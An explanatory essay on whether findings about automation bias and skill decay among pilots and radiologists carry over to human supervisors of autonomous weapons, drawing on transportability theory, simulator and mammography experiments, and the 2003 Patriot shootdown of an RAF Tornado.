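# How far evidence on automation from cockpits and clinics applies to supervisors of lethal weapons

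## Three supervising jobs, and how to judge whether a finding carries over

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Since 2017, a formal group of government experts has met to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that the states in this group disagree about which weapons to ban but broadly agree that some human control must remain. In practice, much of that control falls to a *weapon supervisor*, a person who approves, monitors or can stop an automated system's selection and attack of targets.

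Direct evidence on how well people supervise weapons is scarce, so debates about it borrow from research on pilots and clinicians. Psychologists have studied how pilots work with automation since the 1980s, and clinicians more recently. They have measured both over-reliance on machines and the loss of skill that follows when a machine does the work. But weapon supervisors differ from pilots and clinicians in at least six ways. They seldom learn whether they were right, and often nobody ever establishes the truth. Real engagements can be rare, an enemy is trying to fool them, they may have only seconds, and the act they supervise is killing.

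Opinion on whether the cockpit and clinic findings apply to weapons divides roughly three ways. Some think the findings describe how people deal with automation in general, and expect them to hold for weapons too. Others think weapon supervisors are in a worse position than pilots and clinicians. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". A third group expects trained soldiers to do better than the findings suggest, because armies drill them on their equipment and hold them to account.

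### What the three jobs consist of

An airliner is descending towards an airport at night. The crew has set the autopilot to level off at 4,000 feet, and for the next few minutes the pilot's task is to check that it does. She can see the height, speed and autopilot mode on her displays, and on a clear night she can also see the ground. If a number looks odd, she can compare it with an independent standby instrument, ask the colleague in the next seat, or call the controller. If the autopilot descends past 4,000 feet, she can press a button and fly by hand. At 3,700 feet she can still correct the error. Many cockpit errors leave some chance to recover before a crash, though others don't, especially close to the ground.

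A radiologist who reads mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with a diagnostic aid has a different kind of task. When the aid circles a pale spot, she has to decide whether to call the patient back for tests. She sees the same image that the software processed, and she has time to check images from earlier years, ask a second reader, or order an ultrasound or biopsy. A needless recall causes the patient days of worry and perhaps a needle biopsy. A tumour that both the radiologist and the software miss is worse because it delays treatment by months, though the next screening may still find it.

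Weapon supervision is really two jobs, and debates often run them together.

One job is approving targets. Software combs through drone video, phone data and other reports and proposes a building as a target. An officer sees its location, a picture and perhaps a score on a screen, and says yes or no. The software is a *decision-support system*, which recommends an action and leaves a person to take it. The officer is *in the loop*, which means that nothing fires until the human authorises it. Puscas notes that a weapon that finds a target and presents it to an operator who then decides "is not autonomous per se", although some of its functions may be. How much the officer can check depends on the post. An officer with an hour can ask for another drone pass or call an analyst who knows the street, while one with twenty seconds can only look at the picture again. The decision is fully reversible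 until launch, but not at all after impact.

The other job is monitoring a weapon that fires unless someone stops it. A crew in an air-defence post watches symbols on a radar display and never sees the aircraft themselves. The system labels each track friendly or hostile and launches at the hostile ones. The crew, which is *on the loop*, has to notice a wrong label and halt the launch. It can query the label or radio a neighbouring unit if there is time. Some missiles can be aborted in flight, so the crew may still be able to stop an attack for a short time after launch.

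Being in the loop differs from being on the loop in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. A tired or unsure officer who does nothing lets a target go when in the loop, but lets a lethal attack go ahead when on the loop. On Patriot, one switch changes the same crew's job from authorising launches to halting them.

*Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023), a review of research on people and automation, uses a scheme by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues that splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Target-proposing software takes over the gathering, the analysis, and much of the deciding. A weapon that fires unless someone stops it takes over all four. This suggests that the radiologist's job is roughly like the approving officer's, because each must judge a proposal before anything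 follows from it. The pilot's job is roughly like the air-defence crew's, because the machine is already acting and the human has to spot when to step in. Applying a mammography result to a missile battery in automatic mode therefore means applying it to a different task, even before considering the question of killing.

The pairing is only rough, mainly because a weapon supervisor often lacks independent evidence. A pilot can check the automation against the view from the window and a standby instrument, and a radiologist can check it against the image and later the biopsy. A weapon supervisor often sees the world through the system he is supervising. Puscas makes this point about remotely operated uncrewed systems, whose operators sense the machine only through an interface. If the sensor is wrong, the screen is wrong too, and the supervisor may have nothing else to check it against.

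### Words for what goes wrong

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy, or the other available evidence, warrants. An officer who approves 95 of 100 proposed targets shows no bias if those 95 were sound and he had no evidence against them. An observer would have to know which proposals were wrong to call him biased.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as when the radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software drew a ring. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, as when the software draws no ring and the radiologist misses a tumour she would have caught alone.

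With weapons, the same mistaken strike can be an error of commission or of omission, depending on the supervisor's job. Suppose the software takes a family's car for a military vehicle. An officer who approves the strike commits an error of commission. A crew that monitors the weapon, gets no warning of the mistake, and lets it fire commits an error of omission. The people in the car die in both cases, but the officer has believed a false claim, while the crew has failed to stay alert when nothing seemed to be happening. The same training or screen design may not help with both. An experiment that counts only errors of commission does not measure how a monitoring crew fails.

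*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than one should, typically because it has worked well for a long time. It concerns attention more than judgement. It can go on for years without leading to an error, because it does harm only when the system fails.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, in which a person rejects automated advice that is correct, or more reliable than their own judgement. A radiologist might dismiss a ring that software has drawn round a real tumour, or an air-defence crew might hold fire on a real missile that the system has identified. Hawley, who calls this under-trust, warns of operators who leave the automation too little freedom to cope with a mass missile attack. A measure that only makes supervisors more suspicious will tend to reduce wrong acceptances but increase wrong refusals, and both errors can kill people in air defence.

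*Skill decay* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, here because automation does the task. It can affect a pilot who learned to fly by hand and then spent ten years on autopilot. An officer who has only ever chosen targets from a software list may be bad at finding them himself, but this is not skill decay, because he never learned how.

### The transport formula

The *source job* is the job in which someone measured a finding, and the *receiving job* is the job to which someone wants to apply it. A finding *carries over* if it holds in the receiving job, either as measured or after adjustment for known differences between the two jobs.

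Policymakers have long made the mistake of assuming that what worked in one place will work in another. The philosopher Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates the claim "It works somewhere" from the claim "It will work for us", and illustrates the difference with two nutrition programmes. One, in rural Tamil Nadu in India, combined feeding and health care with lessons for pregnant women on how to nourish their children, and malnutrition fell significantly. The World Bank then funded a programme on the same model in Bangladesh. Six years on, an assessment found malnutrition just as common in the areas with the programme as in the areas without it, even though the caregivers had learned a fair amount from the lessons. Cartwright argues that such failures happen because most policies are only partial causes. They work together with a "support team" of other factors,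 which may be missing in the new place.

A difference between two settings does not by itself prevent a finding from carrying over, since any two settings differ. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers would rather list "threats" to a generalisation, which looks prudent, than state the assumptions that would justify one, which invites attack. The six differences between weapon supervisors and the other supervisors are threats in this sense, and each matters only if it changes the effect in question.

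Pearl and Bareinboim start from a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well at a given age in both cities, the remedy is simple: take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles, and weight it by New York's share of that age group. In symbols:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

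For supervisors, $x$ is what the experimenter sets, such as a piece of wrong advice on the screen, and $y$ is the response of interest, such as the person accepting that advice. The expression $do(x)$ means that someone deliberately put the wrong advice there. In ordinary work, wrong advice may turn up mostly on hard cases, which would mix the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the case. The letter $z$ stands for a circumstance that changes the effect. $P$ is a probability in the source job, and $P^*$ is a probability in the receiving job. The left side is the unknown chance that a weapon supervisor accepts wrong advice. The right side multiplies the chance of acceptance in each circumstance, taken from the clinic, by how often that circumstance arises at the weapon post, and adds up the results.

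The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose experimenters slip wrong advice into a clinic's diagnostic aid. People accept it 10% of the time when they can check the case in some other way, and 60% of the time when they cannot. In this clinic 90% of cases are checkable, so the overall acceptance rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 9% + 6% = 15%. At a weapon post only 30% of cases are checkable. If that is the only difference that matters, the rate there would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 3% + 42% = 45%.

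The difference between the weapon post and the clinic comes entirely from the mix of cases, since the people at the weapon post are no more gullible. Someone who accurately quotes the clinic's 15% in a debate about weapons is therefore off by a factor of three.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

The first condition is that $z$ covers every difference that changes the effect. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) requires researchers to have measured every such factor on which the two populations differ. Suppose that an enemy has designed some of the false targets at the weapon post to look convincing, and that people there accept wrong advice on uncheckable cases 80% of the time instead of 60%. The true rate is then 3% + 56% = 59%, but the formula still gives 45%, and no one could detect the error from the clinic's data.

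The source job must also contain cases of each kind, a condition that statisticians call positivity. Suppose every case in a clinic is checkable, and an experiment there finds that people accept wrong advice 10% of the time. The experiment gives no figure for uncheckable cases, which make up 70% of the work at the weapon post. The rate at the weapon post is then 3% plus 0.7 times an unknown rate, which puts it somewhere between 3% and 73%. Pearl and Bareinboim allow for extra assumptions, and one of these narrows the range a little. If people are never less likely to accept wrong advice when they cannot check it, the unknown rate is at least 10%, and the range becomes 10% to 73%. This is enough to show that the weapon post is no better than the clinic, but not how much worse it is.

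*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two usual ways of handling cases that a study did not cover, and neither helps much here. Researchers can restrict the question to the kinds of case the study did cover, but then they no longer answer the original question, and for weapons the uncheckable cases are the worrying ones. Or they can drop the factor that causes the gap from the calculation, which is safe only if it makes little or no difference. Restricting the question can still be useful. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) stresses that for any experiment there is some population to which its results extend. A clinic finding may well hold for a weapon post that has an hour to decide and a second sensor, but give no evidence about one that has neither.

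Some differences separate the jobs completely. Degtiar and Rose give the example of applying a result from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Hospital type cannot go into $z$, because every case in the study comes from a teaching hospital. Killing on purpose raises the same problem, because it is part of every weapon supervisor's decision to let an attack proceed and of no ordinary decision in a cockpit or a clinic. Reweighting data on pilots or radiologists cannot supply the missing cases. Unless there is some reason to think that intentional killing does not change a given effect, the effect has to be studied in decisions that involve such killing.

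Pearl and Bareinboim add that, for the formula above, $z$ must be something the advice cannot change. It can be whether the supervisor is able to check a case, as long as that is settled before the advice appears. Whether the supervisor actually checked doesn't qualify, because a confident recommendation may be what makes people stop checking. To use actual checking as $z$, the weights must come from how often people at the weapon post check *once they have the advice*, which is much harder to find out.

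They also warn against adjusting for a stand-in instead of the factor that matters. If age matters but a researcher records language skill, the adjustment can go wrong, because people with equal language skill in two cities may differ widely in age. Training hours are an obvious example of a stand-in. Five hundred hours in an airline simulator may represent a very different amount of skill from five hundred hours in an air-defence unit, so a rate measured among people with five hundred hours in one setting may not apply to people with the same hours in the other.

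### Where reweighting runs out

Even a complete list of circumstances is not always enough. Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019), drawing on earlier work by Daniel Steel, distinguishes three ways two settings can differ. Circumstances can be more or less common, as with checkable cases in the invented example. A circumstance can matter in both settings but by different amounts. The causal mechanism can also differ. In Khosrowi's example, extra teaching helps pupils in one school review what they learned in class, but in another it exposes them to ridicule and lowers their results. Reweighting corrects only for how common the circumstances are. If the effect has the opposite sign in the new setting, the formula gives a precise estimate with the wrong sign.

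A second signature could be one such case. In a clinic, a second reader who looks at the image afresh may catch mistakes. At a weapon post, a second officer who sees the same screen and knows that a superior has already agreed might add only confidence. Mammography data cannot settle whether this happens in military units.

Confirming that the clinic's 10% and 60% hold at the weapon post would require measuring acceptance there, which would make the clinic's figures unnecessary. Khosrowi, again following Steel, describes this problem as the extrapolator's circle.

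Steel's solution is to compare the two settings only at a late stage of the mechanism, a bottleneck through which any effect must pass. His example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in several animal species. Researchers could assess whether it also does so in people by comparing a late step in how the body processes the poison, without tracing the whole human mechanism. A similar comparison might work for automation bias. If clinicians go wrong because they stop looking at other evidence once the software has given an answer, researchers could use an eye-tracker in a military simulator to test whether weapon supervisors do the same. A positive result would show that the mechanism is present, but not how often it leads to a wrong strike.

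Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method can be used in all the cases where policymakers need it. In the aflatoxin case, many people had already eaten the poison and doctors had records of who fell ill, but no such records exist for an intervention that nobody has tried. Free bed nets against malaria may work in one region and be used for fishing in another, and statistics collected in a region before the nets arrive cannot show which will happen there. Both situations occur in weapon supervision. Air-defence systems have left a patchy record over decades of service, but there is no record for new target-proposing software in a kind of war that nobody has yet fought. Khosrowi suggests asking the people concerned what they would do, but concedes that they may be overconfident or have reasons to shade the truth. Both problems are serious when soldiers are asked whether they would overrule their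 own equipment.

### Three verdicts

All this leaves three things that one can say about a borrowed finding.

A finding *holds as measured* if nothing that differs between the jobs changes the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim call this direct transportability. Showing it requires an argument, usually about the mechanism, even when nobody has thought of an objection.

A finding *holds after adjustment* if the differences that matter are known, the source job contains cases of each kind, the mechanism is the same, and we know at least roughly how common each kind of case is in the receiving job. After adjustment, the clinic's 15% becomes 45% at the weapon post.

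There is *no basis for a conclusion* if a difference that probably matters is unmeasured, has no counterpart in the source job, or may alter the mechanism. Readers can easily mistake this verdict for good news. The evidence from the clinic with no uncheckable cases was as compatible with 73% as with 3%.

Findings from the same study can differ in how well they carry over. The finding that people sometimes accept wrong automated advice may hold almost anywhere, but the rate at which they accept it needs adjusting. There may be no basis for expecting a particular remedy to have the same effect outside the clinic that tried it, because remedies depend on people having spare time, a second source of evidence and permission to disagree.

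## The view that the cockpit and clinic findings carry over

People who expect the cockpit and clinic findings to hold for weapon supervisors argue that the same causes operate in all three jobs. Checking a machine takes effort, and when the machine is nearly always right, that effort rarely changes anything. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day from software that errs once in a thousand will meet about one mistake in a working month, so he will probably check less carefully than he did in the first week. Skill also fades, because people keep an ability by using it and the machine now does the work. Neither process depends on what the machine is for, so people who hold this view expect the same error among weapon supervisors, even if the rate differs.

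Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka, who ran several of the main experiments, and her colleagues: "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." They add that people slack off when they share a task, and seem to do so even when they share it with a computer. People also tend to treat the computer as an authority. These are ordinary habits that aren't specific to pilots.

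In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a leading voice in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, draws on the automation research to argue that a person who merely approves a machine's choice of target tends to accept it and stop looking for evidence against it. He wants supervisors to have the time and information to deliberate about each target. The legal version of the argument starts from the law of war's requirement that an attacker distinguish fighters from civilians. If a state relies on a supervisor to make that judgement, and supervisors tend to adopt the machine's, then having a supervisor does not ensure that this requirement is met.

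### What students and pilots did with a wrong prompt

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight runs, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge needle entering the red. Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

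Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. They could have avoided all these errors by reading the gauges on the same screen.

The three researchers write in their abstract that unaided participants out-performed aided ones, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have had to fail on roughly a fifth of all events before they were better off without it. This calculation treats every error alike,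 which is reasonable for button presses in a laboratory. Anyone who uses it to defend a weapon has to decide how many correct engagements make up for a strike on the wrong car, and the experiment gives no basis for that decision.

Skitka then tested four remedies on 144 more students. Some worked in pairs instead of alone, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, some were told that they must check each instruction, and others learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error. Working in pairs and seeing "Verify" made no difference. The order to check lowered the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 3.31 out of six, a difference too small to rule out chance. The lesson about automation bias lowered it to 2.59, but none of the remedies reduced errors of omission.

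Two people in front of one screen caught no more than one person did, which is relevant to the idea of a second signature on a strike. The result isn't decisive, because the second student also had multiplication problems to do and so wasn't only checking.

All of these were students, with little training and no career to lose. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether professional pilots would make the same two errors. Aviation Today describes what seem to be the same trials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five signs, besides an alert, that accompany a real engine fire. When the alerting system falsely announced a fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone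 was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

So the pilots could state the right rule but did not follow it. This makes Khosrowi's suggestion to ask people how they would behave look weaker, at least for behaviour of this kind.

The researchers also told some pilots they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked more often and made fewer errors. This leaves open whether an army can produce that feeling or only recruit people who have it.

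### Radiologists, and the difference between a wrong mark and no mark

In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the experimenters made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

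| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal but did not fully protect anyone. People who think the findings carry over cite these numbers more than any others from medicine. However, the study compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions and included no unaided readings, so the gap combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the help of a right one. The 19.8% figure therefore does not show that AI lowered these radiologists' accuracy by 60 points.

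A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on a radiology trade site, describes work by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. Ten readers reviewed test cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking, which examines the mechanism directly, showed only tiny changes. Readers made slightly fewer fixations on those images, and the fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

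The tool also marked some healthy images by mistake, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the tool, compared with 21% without it. Errors of omission therefore rose steeply, but errors of commission did not rise, possibly because a mark gives a reader something to examine and reject, while an unmarked image gives her no reason to look twice. Dratsch and colleagues, however, found that readers accepted many wrong suggestions. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results on commission differ. For example, the tool in Dratsch's experiment graded the whole image, while this one marked a region.

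If the omission result carries over, it applies more to the air-defence crew on the loop than to the officer who approves targets, because nothing on the crew's display prompts them to recheck a wrong label.

### Why good automation gets less checking

People generally check unreliable machines more than reliable ones, so supervision weakens as the machine improves. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017), David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the experiments from psychology and health care and found that people made more errors of reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Users of a steady machine don't get the regular reminders of failure that they would get from an uneven one, so they aren't looking for a rare failure when it happens.

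Skitka's first experiment contains a hint of the same thing within one group. Students who thought that the aid made their responses more accurate committed more errors of both kinds. So did students who said that it let them hand over responsibility. Those who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. (That is how her table of correlations reads. Her text describes the last result the other way round, so it is best not to lean on it.)

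This matters more for accurate weapons than for inaccurate ones. In an example with invented numbers, one system misidentifies 100 targets in every 1,000, and its wary crew stops 80 of the resulting attacks, so 20 mistaken strikes go ahead. A better system misidentifies 10 in 1,000, and its crew, which has seen it work for years, stops 3, so 7 go ahead. The better system is still much safer, but its crew catches only 30% of the errors, compared with 80% for the first crew. A state that tested human oversight on an early, less accurate version and then described it as a safeguard for a later, more accurate one would badly overstate how well that oversight works.

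Opponents and defenders of autonomous weapons can accept this arithmetic and still disagree. A defender who cares about the total number of mistaken strikes will point to the fall from 20 to 7. Someone who thinks a human must actually judge each attack will point out that the human now does a smaller share of the judging. Experiments on automation bias can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the supervisor is there to do.

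Nobody would make a weapon less reliable to keep its crew alert. An army could insert false test cases into the feed, but this has obvious dangers on a live weapon. It could also assume that supervisors of a well-proven system will catch few of its errors, and focus on limiting where and when the system may fire.

### Hand-flying lasts and thinking fades

The evidence on skill decay is thinner than the evidence on over-reliance, and the findings differ by type of skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, into a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. They based their prediction on a 1971 experiment, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept the hand-eye skills they had learned well but lost a significant part of the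 mental ones, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of position.

Manual flying skills also held up in the new experiment. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering guidance switched off, yet most flew that way without serious trouble. During the arrival they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases, compared with 2% on autopilot, though the difference was not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues call this a degree of "rustiness".

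Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, the pilots had to work from paper charts and radio beacons, which all of them had trained on but none had practised with recently. They could operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. One of the 16 pilots completed all three phases without an error of this sort.

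The experimenters also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was off, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters. The other five all left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong at once, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose, which is correct, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning four or more times before they resolved the problem. The pilots noticed problems readily but had trouble working out what they meant. Those who said they sometimes practised puzzling indications in regular training did no better than the rest.

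About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the pilots flew on autopilot, 20% of their answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that a pilot's mental skills fade unless the pilot keeps following what the automation is doing.

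This is plausible, but the study's design can't show it. Nobody tested these 16 pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation. The decay is inferred from poor performance on tasks the pilots had once learned. A third factor, such as tiredness or lack of interest in navigation, could explain the link with mind-wandering.

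If the cockpit pattern carries over, the worse part of it applies to weapon supervisors. Supervising a weapon takes very little hand-eye skill. Supervisors have to keep track of what is where, notice when an indication doesn't fit, and work out why, which are the abilities the pilots had trouble with.

### The colonoscopy study and what followed it

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the study most people now have in mind when they say that AI erodes clinical skill. Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights polyps during a colonoscopy. Whether the software was on depended on the date of the examination, so doctors still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared unaided procedures from the three months before the software arrived with unaided ones from the three months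 after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one growth of the kind that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Two facts suggest the effect is real. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 30% lower than before.

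The case against is at least as strong. The study was a before-and-after comparison and did not randomise doctors to use the software or not. At the start of 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which strongly affects how much they find, and that the patients probably still differed in ways the adjustment missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

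In the study by Budzyń and colleagues, the adenoma detection rate with the software switched on was 25.3%, below the 28.4% recorded before the software was introduced. Randomised trials generally find that such software raises detection, by about 8 percentage points in the pooled figure the study cites. If the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, detection would be low both with and without the software, as it was. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the trials overstate the software's benefit because they compare it with doctors whose unaided detection has already declined. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in those trials had used such software before.

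The timing is also odd. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills probably didn't drift for unrelated reasons, because experienced endoscopists are unlikely to change much over a short period. By the same reasoning, they are unlikely to lose a skill to software in three months. If the drop is real, the doctors may be paying less attention when they work without the software, which is closer to over-reliance than to skill decay. They could presumably recover from that quickly.

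Later work has not confirmed the finding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss. That trial appears to be *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which tracked how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, the quality measure of Norway's national registry. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with the software performed better later, but it included only six endoscopists.

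The clinical evidence cited for skill decay in weapon supervisors comes from one disputed before-and-after comparison. The cockpit evidence is better, though it comes from only 16 pilots.

### Students, simulators and single sites

Critics of applying these findings to weapons supervisors often object that the experiments used students, simulators or one country's hospitals. For over-reliance, the objection about students mostly fails, because airline pilots and radiologists at every level of experience made the same kinds of errors as undergraduates. But the most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many of the wrongly labelled images right as the least experienced, so the 65% error rate among Skitka's students is not a reliable guide to the rate in a trained crew. A West Point experiment is one of the few that have tested soldiers as supervisors.

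The objection about simulators is harder to dismiss, but simulators could bias the results in either direction. Nobody dies in a simulator, so people may check less than they would on the job. But experimenters also plant far more errors than a decent system would make. The aid failed on 12% of events for Skitka's students, and 30% of the later suggestions to Dratsch's radiologists were wrong. If steady accuracy breeds reliance, people who meet a wrong suggestion every few minutes should be more suspicious than someone who has seen a system work for five years. Rare errors are also harder to spot, however much people trust the machine. Both effects could make the laboratory rates too low.

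The objection about single sites applies mainly to the colonoscopy result, where it is fair. Budzyń and colleagues doubt that the effect is specific to the system they studied, because people tend to over-rely on such tools in general. This reply is circular, since it assumes that findings carry over between settings, which the colonoscopy result is supposed to help show.

### From the laboratory to the treaty drafts

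Governments have largely accepted that the finding about over-reliance applies to weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023 and several dozen states have endorsed, calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI, partly to mitigate the risk of automation bias. In the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, the draft text of May 2025 also treats automation bias as something that states should act to reduce, though the draft has no legal force.

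Both texts take the problem from laboratory experiments, and the Declaration also proposes training as the remedy. The experiments support that remedy less well than they support the problem. Alberdi (2009), writing about health care, argues that the word "over-reliance" is misleading because it suggests a lazy or credulous user, which makes training and new procedures look like the natural cure. People using computer support miss things for several reasons, and training does not address all of them. For example, a reader who takes an image the computer left unmarked as weak evidence that nothing is there may be reasoning sensibly, since there usually is nothing there.

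In Skitka's study, students who were taught about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions from the automated aid than students given the ordinary briefing, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to report. If weapon supervisors respond in the same way, training will help the officer who approves targets more than the crew that watches an automatic air-defence system, because the crew's errors are mostly missed events.

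## The view that weapon supervisors are worse placed than pilots and clinicians

The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator belong to a profession that tests them regularly, monitors their flights and investigates its accidents in public. Patriot crews have had much less of this scrutiny. Some people therefore think the civil evidence is too reassuring about weapons. Much of their case comes from Hawley, whom the US Army asked to explain why Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

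The airlines' safety record is reassuring, unlike the laboratory experiments on pilots, but it does not show that soldiers can supervise missiles. A whole industry keeps airliners safe, not just the pilots who supervise the autopilots. The pilots and radiologists in the experiments also had long professional training. Crews with less training could make more errors than any experiment has found, though nobody has measured how many more.

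### A firing mode built for nuclear war

Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which puts the crew in the loop, was a modest step up from the missile system before it. Its automatic mode puts the crew on the loop. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted this mode's firing logic from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when almost any risk of a mistaken shot would have been acceptable. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. In early studies, Hawley advised against using the automatic mode on aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it at all.

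That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army was delighted with the system. It kept relying on automatic mode while cutting training and assigning less experienced people to the crews. Like the World Bank in Bangladesh, the Army assumed that what had worked in one place would work in another.

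### The Tornado

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, describes how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, an automatic radio challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

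The label was wrong because the software's criteria were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The designers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Several things kept the battery's crew from discovering the error. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without the cockpit showing it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

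The board thought the crew had about a minute to decide, and the software would probably have changed the label if they had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time they had to decide at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because a crew can do some checking in a minute and almost none in ten seconds.

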